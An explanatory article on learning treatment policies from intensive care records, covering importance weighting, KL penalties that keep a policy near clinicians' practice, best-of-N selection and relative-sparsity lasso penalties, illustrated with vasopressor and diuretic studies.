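# Keeping learned treatment policies close to the standard of care: KL penalties and relative sparsity

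## How a treatment policy is learned from hospital records

A treatment policy is a rule that gives the probability of each treatment for a patient with given characteristics. Researchers estimate such policies from electronic health records, which contain thousands of past treatment decisions and the patients' later outcomes. This is called offline policy learning because it uses only recorded data, without trying treatments on new patients. Clinicians already follow a policy, even if it is unwritten. If the records give reason to treat some patients differently, someone has to decide how far a new policy may depart from current care.

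A recent example comes from septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure that follows infection. Doctors usually start with norepinephrine, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by constricting blood vessels), and may later add a second one, vasopressin. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals and obtained a rule that recommends vasopressin more often than clinicians gave it. According to Lesnick's summary for the website JournalFeed, the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while 31% received it. The timing changed less drastically. The rule adds vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 μg/kg/min, while clinicians waited until 0.37. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a review, notes that an earlier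 trial, VANISH, had started vasopressin at about 0.16.

Patients whose care matched the rule died less often in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians reading such studies, advises caution because the benefit is larger than earlier evidence would suggest. Randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (95% interval 0.87 to 1.04).

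Whether to give any vasopressor to an intensive care patient with low blood pressure is a simpler decision, and it can serve as the running example. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which publishes international guidelines, suggests fluids first and a vasopressor if the low pressure persists, and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. Practice varies, and policy learning depends on that variation, because if clinicians always treated similar patients the same way, their records would contain no data on the alternative.

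### From recorded choices to a standard-of-care policy

*Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2023) sets up this decision with MIMIC-III, a freely available database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital. The state, s, consists of nine patient characteristics at the moment of decision: mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat), heart rate, urine output, lactate, a coma score, creatinine, inspired oxygen, bilirubin and platelet count. The action, a, is 1 if the patient receives a vasopressor over the next 15 minutes and 0 otherwise. The reward, R, is the MAP at the end of those 15 minutes.

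One patient entered the data with a MAP of 58 mmHg, under the threshold of 60 that defines low pressure. Clinicians started a vasopressor within minutes, but after 15 minutes the MAP had dropped to 48. They kept the infusion running, and at 30 minutes the MAP was 53. The record for the decision to continue has a starting MAP of 48, a = 1 and R = 53, but what the MAP would have been without the drug is unknown.

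The value of a policy, V, is the average reward expected if clinicians followed it. V depends on the choice of reward, and final MAP is a crude one. For septic shock, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign recommends an initial target of 65 mmHg over higher targets, but this reward is higher for a final MAP of 85 than for 65. It also does not include side effects or survival.

A logistic policy turns the characteristics into a probability of treatment:

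π_β(treat | s) = expit(βᵀs) = exp(βᵀs) / (1 + exp(βᵀs))

Here βᵀs is the sum of the characteristics, each multiplied by its own coefficient. A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a sum of 2 gives 88% and a sum of −2 gives 12%. The suggested policy, π_β, is the one being learned. The standard-of-care policy, π_b, which many papers call the behaviour or behavioural policy, has the same form but its own coefficients, b.

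Researchers estimate b by maximum likelihood, choosing the coefficients that make the clinicians' recorded decisions most probable. This step is an ordinary logistic regression that predicts the treatment and doesn't use outcomes. Dividing each characteristic by its standard deviation before fitting makes the coefficients comparable.

*Inference for relative sparsity* (Weisenthal, Thurston and Ertefaie, 2023) uses the same database and reports the fitted coefficients for a version with two successive decisions. The coefficient on lactate, a marker of poor circulation, is 0.426, so a rise of one standard deviation multiplies the odds of treatment by about 1.5. The coefficient on the coma score is −0.585, and since a higher score means a more alert patient, clinicians treated alert patients less. The coefficient on MAP is only −0.070, and its 95% interval includes zero, even though the drug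 raises blood pressure. This may be because every patient in the data had low pressure to begin with.

A calibration curve tests whether π_b describes the clinicians' decisions well. Weisenthal and colleagues fitted the model on half of the data, then compared its predicted probabilities in the other half with the proportion of patients who actually received a vasopressor. They repeated this over many random splits and averaged the curves. Points on the diagonal indicate agreement. An S-shaped curve suggests that the model is too simple to capture the clinicians' behaviour, and a mirrored S suggests overfitting. Their curve ran close to the diagonal, which is some evidence of a good fit. However, a model that predicted the overall treatment rate for every patient would also be well calibrated, and a calibration curve cannot reveal factors that influenced the clinicians but were never recorded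 by the hospital.

### Estimating the value of a policy nobody has followed

The records come from patients treated under π_b, while the question is what would happen under π_β. Importance weighting bridges the two by counting some recorded patients more heavily than others. Let p(s) be the share of patients in state s, and r(s, a) the average reward of patients in that state who receive action a. The value of the suggested policy is

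V(β) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_a π_β(a | s) r(s, a)

Multiplying and dividing each term by π_b(a | s) changes nothing, as long as that probability is never zero:

V(β) = Σ_s p(s) Σ_a π_b(a | s) × (π_β(a | s) / π_b(a | s)) × r(s, a) = E_b[(π_β/π_b) R]

E_b is an average over patients treated under the standard of care, and the database holds the records of such patients. The researcher needs no model of how patients respond to the drug, because that response is the same under both policies and cancels out of the ratio. For each patient, the researcher computes the weight w = π_β/π_b at the treatment the patient received, then averages w × R across patients.

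In an example with five invented patients, the weight for each untreated patient is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of not treating, so patient C has a weight of 0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

| Patient | Received vasopressor | π_b(treat) | π_β(treat) | Weight w | Final MAP (R) | w × R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 62 | 74.4 |
| B | yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 58 | 58.0 |
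| C | no | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 55 | 44.0 |
| D | no | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 60 | 30.0 |
| E | yes | 0.05 | 0.60 | 12.0 | 70 | 840.0 |

For patients A to D alone, the last column sums to 206.4, and dividing by four gives 51.6 mmHg. This is lower than any of the four recorded pressures because the weights happen to sum to 3.5 instead of 4. Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects this and gives 59.0 mmHg. Statisticians call this the self-normalised estimate, and Weisenthal and colleagues use it in *Inference for relative sparsity*. It has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

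Clinicians treat patients like E 5% of the time, and the suggested policy would treat them 60% of the time, so E has a weight of 12. Including E raises the plain average to 209 mmHg. The self-normalised estimate is a plausible 67.5 mmHg, but E accounts for 77% of the total weight. If E's final MAP had been 50 instead of 70, the estimate would have been 52.0. The recorded average of the five patients is 61 when E's MAP is 70 and 57 when it is 50, so changing this one patient's outcome moves the suggested policy from 6.5 mmHg better than current care to 5 mmHg worse.

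The formula is correct. Among twenty patients like E, on average one receives the drug and has a weight of 12, and nineteen go without and have weights of about 0.42, which makes a total of 20. The weights therefore average 1 over many patients, but when a treatment is rare, it can take a very large number of patients for the average to settle there. In *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove that the variance of the doubly robust estimator, which adds a model of outcomes to the weighting, grows in proportion to one over the probability of the treatment in question. They give vasopressor records, with far fewer treated than untreated patients, as a case where this matters. In a toy example with 1,000 sampled individuals and two policies, one of them rarely followed in the data, the noise led the algorithm to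 choose the worse policy 36.5% of the time.

A randomised trial fits the same formula with π_b = 0.5 for everyone, as *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) notes. This design avoids the problem because no weight can exceed 2.

### Several decisions in a row

Intensive care involves many decisions per patient, and the weight of a patient's whole history is the product of the weights at each step:

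w = Π_t π_β(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t)

Even modest ratios compound quickly over several decisions. A patient with a ratio of 2 at each of ten decisions has a weight of 1,024, and a patient with a ratio of one half at each has a weight of about 0.001.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a treatment policy from the records of sepsis patients in MIMIC-III. Every four hours, the policy chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, and it always chose the same combination for a given state. Under such a policy, one disagreement with the clinicians sets the weight of a patient's entire history to zero. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average kept a weight above zero. Even a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action left only 167 with a weight above zero.

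The patients whose treatment matched the learned policy also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals against 13 in the data as a whole. With one of the estimators, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared to outperform all the others, because the only patients who matched it were well enough to need neither. Gottesman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to inspect the distribution of the weights before trusting an estimate, and to prefer policies that allow more than one action.

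### What the estimate takes for granted

Reading the weighted average as a prediction about real patients requires four assumptions.

Positivity means that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving every treatment. Data can test this roughly, and Weisenthal and colleagues did so before their analysis. With nine characteristics, hardly any two patients are alike, so the analyst has to rely on the fitted π_b to judge which treatments were rare. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard algorithm to their sepsis data, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Clinicians had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm rated minimal treatment higher despite having almost no data on it.

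Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is the same as it would have been if the new policy had assigned the same treatment. No interference means that one patient's treatment does not affect another patient's outcome. Weisenthal and colleagues consider both assumptions reasonable here, more for medical than statistical reasons. Consistency is somewhat less plausible when "treat" covers five different drugs at any dose, as in their analysis.

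The last assumption is that there are no unmeasured confounders, meaning unrecorded factors that affected both the treatment and the outcome. If clinicians gave vasopressors to patients who looked worse in ways the database does not capture, the drug will appear less effective than it is. Analysis of the same records cannot rule this out, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer more precise. Researchers usually guard against the problem by asking clinicians what they take into account and checking that the database contains it.

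### Why the highest-value policy always or never treats

Suppose that all four assumptions hold and the value of every policy is known exactly. The policy with the highest value is still an extreme one. Write Δ(s) = r(s, 1) − r(s, 0) for the average gain from treating patients in state s. Then

V(π) = Σ_s p(s) × (r(s, 0) + π(treat | s) × Δ(s))

For each kind of patient, the value is a linear function of the probability of treatment, so it is highest when that probability is 0 or 1. The best probability is 1 if the gain from treatment, Δ(s), is positive and 0 if it is negative, however small the difference. If a certain kind of patient would average 60.0 mmHg with the drug and 59.9 without it, the value-maximising policy treats all such patients, even though clinicians may have been divided for good reasons. Weisenthal and colleagues reach the same result for several decisions in a row by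 working backwards from the last one.

A logistic policy can never exactly match the ideal rule, because expit equals 1 only at infinity. Suppose the policy uses a single characteristic x, and treatment helps when x is above zero and harms when it is below. For a patient with x = 0.5, a coefficient of 2 gives a treatment probability of 73%, a coefficient of 10 gives 99.3%, and a coefficient of 20 gives 99.995%. Each increase in the coefficient raises the policy's value a little, so no finite coefficient is best. With more characteristics, at least one coefficient grows without limit in this way, provided that a logistic policy can come close to the ideal rule.

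An infinite coefficient cannot have a confidence interval. A coefficient that keeps growing also outweighs the others, so the policy ends up ignoring most of what clinicians look at. And a policy that treats with certainty gives zero weight to every similar patient who went untreated, so its value is estimated from fewer records. Maximising the estimated value thus pushes the policy towards the region where the estimate is least reliable.

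### Two meanings of "close"

Pure imitation, with β = b, is the other extreme. It is safe in the sense that nothing changes, but it ignores outcomes, and Weisenthal points out that copying a medical community that does not know how to treat a disease will not cure anyone. As early as 2018, Gottesman and colleagues recommended policies between these extremes that are not too dissimilar from what physicians already do. However, "similar" can mean two things, and a policy can be similar in one sense but not the other.

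A new policy can be close to the standard of care in its treatment probabilities, so that a patient is about as likely to receive the drug as before, or in its coefficients, so that few of the weights on patient characteristics have changed. Suppose that each characteristic is measured in standard deviations from its average, and that a new policy shifts all nine coefficients by 0.05. A patient who is one standard deviation from the average on every characteristic, always in the direction that favours treatment, goes from a 50% chance of treatment to 61%, and most patients' chances change less. Care hardly changes, but a doctor who wants to know what is different has nine changes to understand. If the policy instead shifts only the coefficient on MAP, by 3, the doctor has one change to understand, but a patient whose MAP is one standard deviation from the average can go from 50% to 95%.

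A KL penalty keeps the new policy's treatment probabilities close to current ones, and relative sparsity limits how many coefficients change. Weisenthal and colleagues want both, for different reasons. Staying close to current probabilities protects patients if the reward is badly chosen, since clinicians presumably weigh survival and side effects, which final MAP leaves out. Changing few coefficients is meant to make the new policy easier to explain to the people who would have to adopt it.

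## Sepsis resuscitation: a KL limit on treatment probabilities

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Between a suggested policy π and the standard-of-care policy π_b, for patients in state s, it is

KL(π‖π_b) = Σ_a π(a | s) × log(π(a | s) / π_b(a | s))

The logarithms are natural, so the divergence is in nats. It is zero if both policies give the same probabilities and positive if they differ, and it depends on the order of the two policies. For example, if clinicians treat 30% of patients of some kind and the new policy would treat 90%, KL(π‖π_b) is 0.79 and KL(π_b‖π) is 1.03.

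A KL penalty subtracts the divergence, averaged over patients, from the value of the policy:

V(π) − γ KL(π‖π_b)

The weight γ sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset each nat of divergence from π_b. With final MAP as the reward, γ = 2 requires a gain of 2 mmHg per nat. The best policy is the all-or-nothing rule at γ = 0 and approaches π_b as γ grows.

### How far a treatment probability moves

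With one decision per patient, a short calculation gives the best policy exactly, provided that the policy can set the probability for each kind of patient separately. Write p for the suggested probability of treatment and q for the clinicians' probability. The terms of the objective that depend on p are

p × Δ(s) − γ × [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

where Δ(s) is again the average gain from treating patients in state s. The derivative with respect to p is zero when

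log(p/(1 − p)) = log(q/(1 − q)) + Δ(s)/γ

So the log-odds of treatment equal the clinicians' log-odds plus the benefit of treatment divided by γ. Suppose clinicians treat 30% of such patients and the benefit of treatment is 2 mmHg. Without a penalty, the best policy treats all of them. With γ = 2, the log-odds rise by 1, from −0.85 to 0.15, and the probability of treatment becomes 0.54. With γ = 10, they rise by only 0.2, and the probability becomes 0.34.

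Equivalently, the penalty multiplies the clinicians' odds by exp(Δ/γ), so a rare treatment stays rare. With Δ = γ = 2, a treatment that clinicians give to 1% of patients goes up to 2.7%. This also limits the importance weights, because the ratio p/q cannot exceed exp(Δ/γ), or 2.7 in this example. At γ = 2, raising a 5% chance of treatment to 60%, as happened to the invented patient E, would require a benefit of 6.7 mmHg. But Δ(s) is estimated from the records, and an error in it moves the probability as much as a real benefit of the same size would.

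Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state the solution for any number of options. They work on language models, where developers use the same penalty to keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. In the notation used here, the solution is

π(a | s) ∝ π_b(a | s) × exp(r(s, a)/γ)

An option that π_b never chooses keeps a probability of zero, however good its estimated reward.

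The formula also shows why a KL penalty does not produce sparsity. If the benefit is a weighted sum of the patient characteristics, Δ(s) = δᵀs, and the standard of care is the logistic policy with coefficients b, then the log-odds under the new policy are bᵀs + δᵀs/γ. The new policy is therefore logistic as well, with coefficients

β = b + δ/γ

Suppose the benefit falls by 1 mmHg for each standard deviation of MAP and rises by 0.4 mmHg for each standard deviation of lactate. With γ = 2, the fitted MAP coefficient moves from −0.070 to −0.570 and the lactate coefficient from 0.426 to 0.626. With γ = 10, they move to −0.170 and 0.466. A larger γ shrinks all the changes in proportion, but a coefficient stays at its old value only if the benefit does not depend on that characteristic, and an estimate of δ from real data is practically never exactly zero. Keeping some coefficients unchanged requires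 a separate penalty on the coefficients themselves.

### Which policy comes first

Weisenthal and colleagues use the opposite order, KL(π_b‖π_β), in the objective to which they then add the coefficient penalty. This version splits into two parts:

KL(π_b‖π_β) = E_b[log π_b(A | S)] − E_b[log π_β(A | S)]

The first part does not involve β. The second is the average log-likelihood of the recorded treatments under the new policy, which is the quantity that logistic regression maximises. Subtracting γ times the divergence is therefore the same as adding γ times this log-likelihood, apart from a constant. The researcher can compute the log-likelihood from the recorded treatments without importance weights. When there are several decisions in a row, the logarithm turns the product of their probabilities into a sum. The log-likelihood usually varies much less than the estimated value, so a larger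 γ also makes the estimate of β less variable. Weisenthal and colleagues suggest choosing γ partly by how much the estimated coefficients vary in training data.

With this order, the best probability for one decision satisfies p − q = (Δ/γ) × p(1 − p). When the change is small, this is nearly the same log-odds shift as before, so every coefficient again generally changes. The two versions differ for rare treatments. For example, if Δ = γ, then p = √q.

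| Clinicians' probability of treatment | Best probability, penalty KL(π‖π_b) | Best probability, penalty KL(π_b‖π) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 71% |
| 30% | 54% | 55% |
| 5% | 13% | 22% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3.2% |

In the extreme case where clinicians never give the treatment, KL(π‖π_b) is infinite for any policy that sometimes gives it, but KL(π_b‖π) can stay finite. It is 0.69 for a policy that treats half of these patients, and with an estimated benefit of 4 mmHg and γ = 2, that policy is the best one under the penalized objective. A logistic π_b never reaches zero, and Weisenthal and colleagues assume positivity anyway, so in their setting the two divergences differ only in degree. But their penalty still offers weak protection against treatments that the records barely cover.

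KL(π_b‖π) strongly protects against the opposite change, in which the new policy abandons something clinicians do. If clinicians treat half of the patients and the new policy would treat none, KL(π‖π_b) is only 0.69, while KL(π_b‖π) is infinite. A policy that always or never treats therefore cannot be optimal under KL(π_b‖π) if clinicians sometimes did otherwise. This keeps the coefficients finite for any γ above zero, although they can grow without limit when γ = 0.

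### From simulated robots to low blood pressure

Weisenthal and colleagues took the name of their KL-penalised objective from robotics. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), Schulman, Levine and colleagues taught simulated robots to swim, hop and walk. Their algorithm runs the current policy to collect data, then looks for a better policy whose average divergence from the current one, KL(π_old‖π_new), stays under a fixed limit, and repeats the cycle with the new policy. They first proved that a large enough KL penalty guarantees that no update lowers the expected reward. The penalty the proof requires makes the steps very small, so they used a limit instead.

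That limit applies to each update separately, so the policy can still move far from its starting point over many updates. The change from 30% to 34% in the example above raises the log-odds of treatment by 0.2, and twenty updates of that size would take the probability to 96%. In robotics this is harmless, because the algorithm gathers fresh data after every update. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) still includes the method among its baselines for sepsis treatment, where it can try its policies on simulated patients. An algorithm that learns from hospital records cannot gather new data this way. Weisenthal and colleagues keep the KL term but fix its reference point at the clinicians' policy.

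Researchers in offline learning already commonly measured how far a learned policy was from the one that produced the data. Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put several such methods into one framework and compared them on four simulated robots, using five datasets of a million recorded steps for each robot. They measured the distance as KL(π‖π_b), in that order, and tried three alternatives, including a second way of estimating KL. All four led to policies clearly better than the partly trained policy that produced the data, and none was consistently best. Plain imitation never improved on that policy.

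Other researchers had argued that a policy should only have to stay within the range of recorded actions, without matching how often each one occurs. Wu and colleagues saw no benefit from this looser constraint on their robots, but expected it might matter in smaller problems or those with a single decision, and the vasopressor example is both. Their results also depended heavily on the penalty weight and the learning rate, which they could tune by running each policy on the simulated robot. A hospital choosing γ can rely only on value estimates like those made during training, which Wu and colleagues found to be a poor indicator of real performance.

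Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *POPCORN*, applied related ideas to treating low blood pressure, using 10,142 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III and the same nine measurements as in the running example. Every hour their policy chooses among 20 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, and the reward stops rising once MAP reaches 65. Their objective adds the policy's estimated value to the likelihood of the patients' recorded measurements, with no KL penalty. The likelihood term keeps their model of how patients respond to treatment close to the data, but it does not keep the policy close to what clinicians did.

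On the real records, this alone left the estimated value too noisy to use, so they added two restrictions. One bars any treatment that clinicians would have chosen with a probability below 3%. The other penalises a small effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones:

ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size for the five invented patients, with weights of 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 12, is 1.6. Without patient E, who has the weight of 12, it is 3.7 out of 4. Of the policies that Futoma and colleagues compared, their own gave treatment probabilities closest to the clinicians'. They describe its estimated value as equal to or slightly better than that of current care.

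### The best of N proposals

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) limits the KL divergence without adding a penalty to the objective. Every four hours, the system chooses one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five vasopressor levels with one of five intravenous fluid levels. Level 0 means none, and levels 1 to 4 are the quartiles of the doses clinicians gave.

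A language model first learns to imitate the clinicians. It takes 20 measurements as labelled text and produces one digit for the vasopressor and one for the fluid. Because Pei and colleagues allow only the digits 0 to 4, they can calculate the exact probability of each of the 25 treatments. The system draws N proposals from this distribution. A second model, the critic, is trained on the records to estimate each treatment's long-term value, based on whether patients left hospital alive. It produces two estimates per treatment, and the system gives priority to proposals whose two estimates roughly agree. Among those, it picks the one with the highest estimated value.

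If the critic ranks a treatment first, the policy chooses it whenever it is among the proposals. A treatment with a probability of 10% under the imitation model therefore has a 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% chance of being chosen with four proposals and a 57% chance with eight. If its probability under the imitation model is 1%, the chance is 8% even with eight proposals. With N proposals, no treatment can become more than N times as likely as it is under the imitation model.

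The divergence from the imitation model p at each decision also has a limit that depends only on N:

KL(π_N‖p) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

This is 0.64 nats for N = 4 and 1.20 nats for N = 8, whatever the critic has learned. Beirami and colleagues proved that the right-hand side is only an upper bound on the divergence, though researchers had often treated it as the exact value. In their example, one of two equally likely options is better than the other. The true divergence is 0.67 nats for N = 8 and can never exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close to exact only when the same option is unlikely to come up twice among the N draws. In the sepsis problem, repeats are common because the imitation model spreads its probability over the equivalent of about seven treatments.

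Even so, 1.20 nats allows a large departure from clinicians' practice. A policy reaches that divergence if it always treats a type of patient that clinicians treat 30% of the time. The limit also applies separately to each decision, and patients in the test data had almost ten decisions on average. The selection uses only the critic's ranking, so a treatment with a tiny estimated advantage gains as much probability as one with a large advantage. Under a KL penalty, the shift is proportional to the estimated benefit.

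Pei and colleagues trained the system on 4,043 patients with sepsis from MIMIC-III, used 450 more for tuning and tested it on another 500, of whom 15% died. They scored survival as 1 and death as −1, with a discount of 1% for each four-hour step. Their main estimate is doubly robust, and a second uses the outcome model without importance weights.

| Policy | Doubly robust value (95% interval) | Outcome model alone |
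|---|---|---|
| Estimated standard of care | 0.667 (0.644 to 0.691) | 0.567 |
| Imitation model alone (N = 1) | −0.108 (−0.367 to 1.411) | 0.583 |
| Best of 4 | 0.977 (0.798 to 1.046) | 0.687 |
| Best of 8 | 0.881 (0.762 to 0.968) | 0.685 |

The best-of-8 policy's estimated value was 0.214 higher than that of the standard of care (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). Halving N, which roughly halves the KL limit, did not lower the estimated value. A small numerical network did about as well as the language model, so the gain comes from the selection step rather than the use of language.

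The size of the gain is a reason for caution. Without the discount, a gain of 0.214 would correspond to about 11 fewer deaths per 100 patients, when only 15 per 100 died. With the discount and stays of the recorded length, a policy under which everyone survived would score about 0.92, which is less than the estimate for the best of 4. Pei and colleagues warn against reading the values as changes in mortality.

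Much of this comes from the weights. The effective sample size for the best-of-8 policy was 1.9 out of 500 patients, and a single patient carried two thirds of the total weight. The doubly robust estimate therefore depends mostly on its outcome model. The second estimate uses the same model, so the agreement between the two is only weak evidence that they are right. The confidence intervals also leave out the uncertainty in the fitted models.

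A policy with a strict KL limit can still have little overlap with the records, partly because small differences compound over a stay. Even a numerical model trained purely to imitate the clinicians had an effective sample size of just 2.5. The order of the KL divergence is probably another reason. In the example with two equally likely options, choosing the best of eight cuts the worse option from 50% to 0.4%. KL(π_N‖p) is still only 0.67, because this order penalizes abandoning a treatment only slightly, while the reverse order gives 2.08. If clinicians often gave the treatment that the critic ranks low, the new policy almost never matches them. Pei and colleagues capped the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at a factor of 20 in either direction, and the cap affected 47% of the recorded decisions, compared with 0.2% for the numerical imitation model.

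The limit had some benefit. When the critic chose freely among all 25 treatments, the cap affected 92% of decisions, and the outcome model's estimated value was no higher. But the limit is relative to the imitation model, and Pei and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee the records cover the chosen treatments.

They limited the policy more directly when they tested the system on 571 patients from a hospital in Beijing, 34% of whom died. In this test, the policy chose only the vasopressor level. They blended it with a model of the local clinicians until no treatment probability differed from the clinicians' by more than a factor of 20 and the effective sample size in held-out training data was at least 10%. The estimated gain over the clinicians was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The patients and treatment options differ too much for a clean comparison, but with adequate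 overlap the evidence of a benefit was no longer clear.

### When current care is poor

All of these methods assume that clinicians' behaviour is a sensible starting point. If it is not, staying close to it preserves the mistake. Weisenthal imagines doctors who prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins by looking only at cholesterol levels, not at whether patients go on to have heart attacks. A penalty lets the learned policy depart somewhat from what these doctors do, but Weisenthal concedes that it is difficult to know how large the penalty should be. Doctors make the same choice informally. When a patient wants to avoid side effects above all else, a doctor may advise against a statin that most colleagues would prescribe, which amounts to setting the penalty to zero for that patient.

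The log-odds formula implies that the penalty makes a mistake hardest to correct when nearly all clinicians make it. Suppose a drug helps a certain kind of patient but only 5% of them receive it. With γ = 2, the estimated benefit must reach 5.9 mmHg before the penalised policy treats half of them, and with γ = 10 it must reach 29 mmHg. If clinicians already treated half of these patients, any estimated benefit would lead the policy to treat more than half.

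A study of loop diuretics gives this objection some support. These drugs make the kidneys excrete more salt and water, and doctors use them when fluid in the lungs leaves a patient short of breath. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, analysed 36,570 hospital stays in Michigan and learned a policy for whether to give the drug each day. They sorted patients into 60 clinical states. In 36 of them the choice seemed to make little difference, and the policy left it to the clinicians. In 22 it recommended what most clinicians did. In the remaining two it always recommended the drug, although clinicians gave it only about a third of the time.

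Across the 6,805 stays in the test data, the policy lowered estimated mortality from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a 95% interval for the reduction of −0.03 to 1.05 percentage points. Among the 2,152 stays that included one of the two disputed states, estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%, a reduction of 1.6 points (0.4 to 2.8). The estimated gain was largest where the policy departed most from the clinicians, and a KL penalty would have removed much of it. In a one-decision version with Δ = γ, the probability of treatment would rise from 34% to 58% instead of 100%, which yields 37% of the gain.

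This pattern is partly arithmetic, because a policy gains nothing where it agrees with clinicians. Any estimated gain, whether real or an error, has to come from the patients it would treat differently. Defenders of keeping policies close to standard care can add that the records also hold the least evidence about these patients.

In this study, that reply is only partly right. The effective sample size was 550 out of 2,152 (26%) for the stays with disputed states, compared with 3,168 out of 6,805 (47%) for the test data as a whole. The evidence was thinner, but 550 is usable and far above the 1.9 in the sepsis study. Clinicians had given the drug on 454 of 1,326 patient-days in one disputed state and on 568 of 1,614 in the other, so a day on which they gave it has a weight of only about 2.9. The main weakness is that there were only about 82 deaths (3.8% of the 2,152 stays), and the estimated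 benefit depends on how the weights are distributed among those patients.

Lee and colleagues achieved this good overlap by excluding actions that clinicians rarely took and by selecting policies partly for their effective sample size. When they removed the rule that leaves unimportant decisions to clinicians, every policy's effective sample size was below 10% of the validation data. Their final policy disagreed with the average clinician on 21% of days, slightly less than the 23% on which clinicians disagreed among themselves. The study therefore supports departing from the majority where clinicians are divided, but it provides no evidence on treatments that nearly all clinicians avoid. The objection to staying close to standard care is strongest for those treatments, and the records contain the least data on them.

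Overlap also does not explain why clinicians held back. Patients in the two disputed states were somewhat older and had mild kidney impairment, which Lee and colleagues suggest may have made clinicians hesitate. If they held back partly for reasons the records do not capture, unmeasured confounding could make the drug look beneficial even if it did nothing.

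## Relative sparsity: letting only a few coefficients change

To judge whether unrecorded reasons lie behind a recommendation, doctors need to know how it differs from what they do now. A KL penalty helps little with this because it usually changes every coefficient slightly. Weisenthal (2026), in *An adaptive variance estimator for relative sparsity*, argues that a policy with few changes is particularly valuable when the case for it depends on assumptions about confounding. If only the weight on lactate has changed, a doctor can consider whether an unrecorded factor related to lactate could have misled the analysis.

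### A lasso centred on current care

Weisenthal and colleagues introduced the method in *Relative Sparsity for Medical Decision Problems*, for a single decision per patient. The suggested policy maximises

V(β) − λ‖β − b‖₁, where ‖β − b‖₁ = Σ_k |β_k − b_k|

The penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute changes in the coefficients. This first version has no KL term.

The ordinary lasso, a standard method for choosing variables in regression, penalises Σ_k |β_k| and so pulls coefficients towards zero. A coefficient of zero removes the characteristic from the model, which makes a prediction model simpler. But if clinicians rely on lactate, a treatment policy that leaves it out is a large departure from current care. The relative sparsity penalty instead pulls each coefficient towards the clinicians' coefficient b_k, so it stays at b_k unless moving it raises the policy's value by more than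 the added penalty. This is equivalent to an ordinary lasso on the differences d = β − b.

Takada and Fujisawa (2020), in *Transfer Learning via ℓ1 Regularization*, had already used such a penalty to update prediction models as new data arrive. Their method penalizes both differences from an earlier estimate and distance from zero, and setting one tuning parameter to zero leaves only the penalty on differences from the earlier estimate. Their motive was similar, since a model is easier to manage if an update changes few of its parameters.

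A toy example with three characteristics shows the arithmetic. It replaces the value function with a quadratic approximation:

V(β) ≈ V_max − (c/2) Σ_k (β_k − m_k)²

Here m_k are the value-maximising coefficients and c sets how quickly value falls away from them. A real value function is not quadratic, and its best coefficients may be infinite, but the approximation gives a solution that one can work out by hand:

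β_k = b_k + sign(m_k − b_k) × max(|m_k − b_k| − λ/c, 0)

Each coefficient moves from b_k towards m_k and stops short by the threshold λ/c. If the distance is smaller than the threshold, the coefficient does not move at all. With a threshold of 0.4, the results are:

| Characteristic | Standard of care (b) | Value-maximising (m) | Distance | Relative sparsity (β) | Ordinary lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
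| x₁ | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| x₃ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The ordinary lasso gives a policy with only two non-zero coefficients, but all three coefficients differ from their values under current care. Relative sparsity keeps all three characteristics in the policy and changes only the weight on x₁.

For a real value function V, the coefficients similarly start to move away from b, and so from current care, when the slope of V at b along at least one coefficient is steeper than λ.

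### Why the standard of care comes first

Weisenthal and colleagues distinguish their penalty from fusion penalties, which pull two sets of unknown coefficients toward each other. They first estimate b by logistic regression on the clinicians' decisions, then hold it fixed while they search for β.

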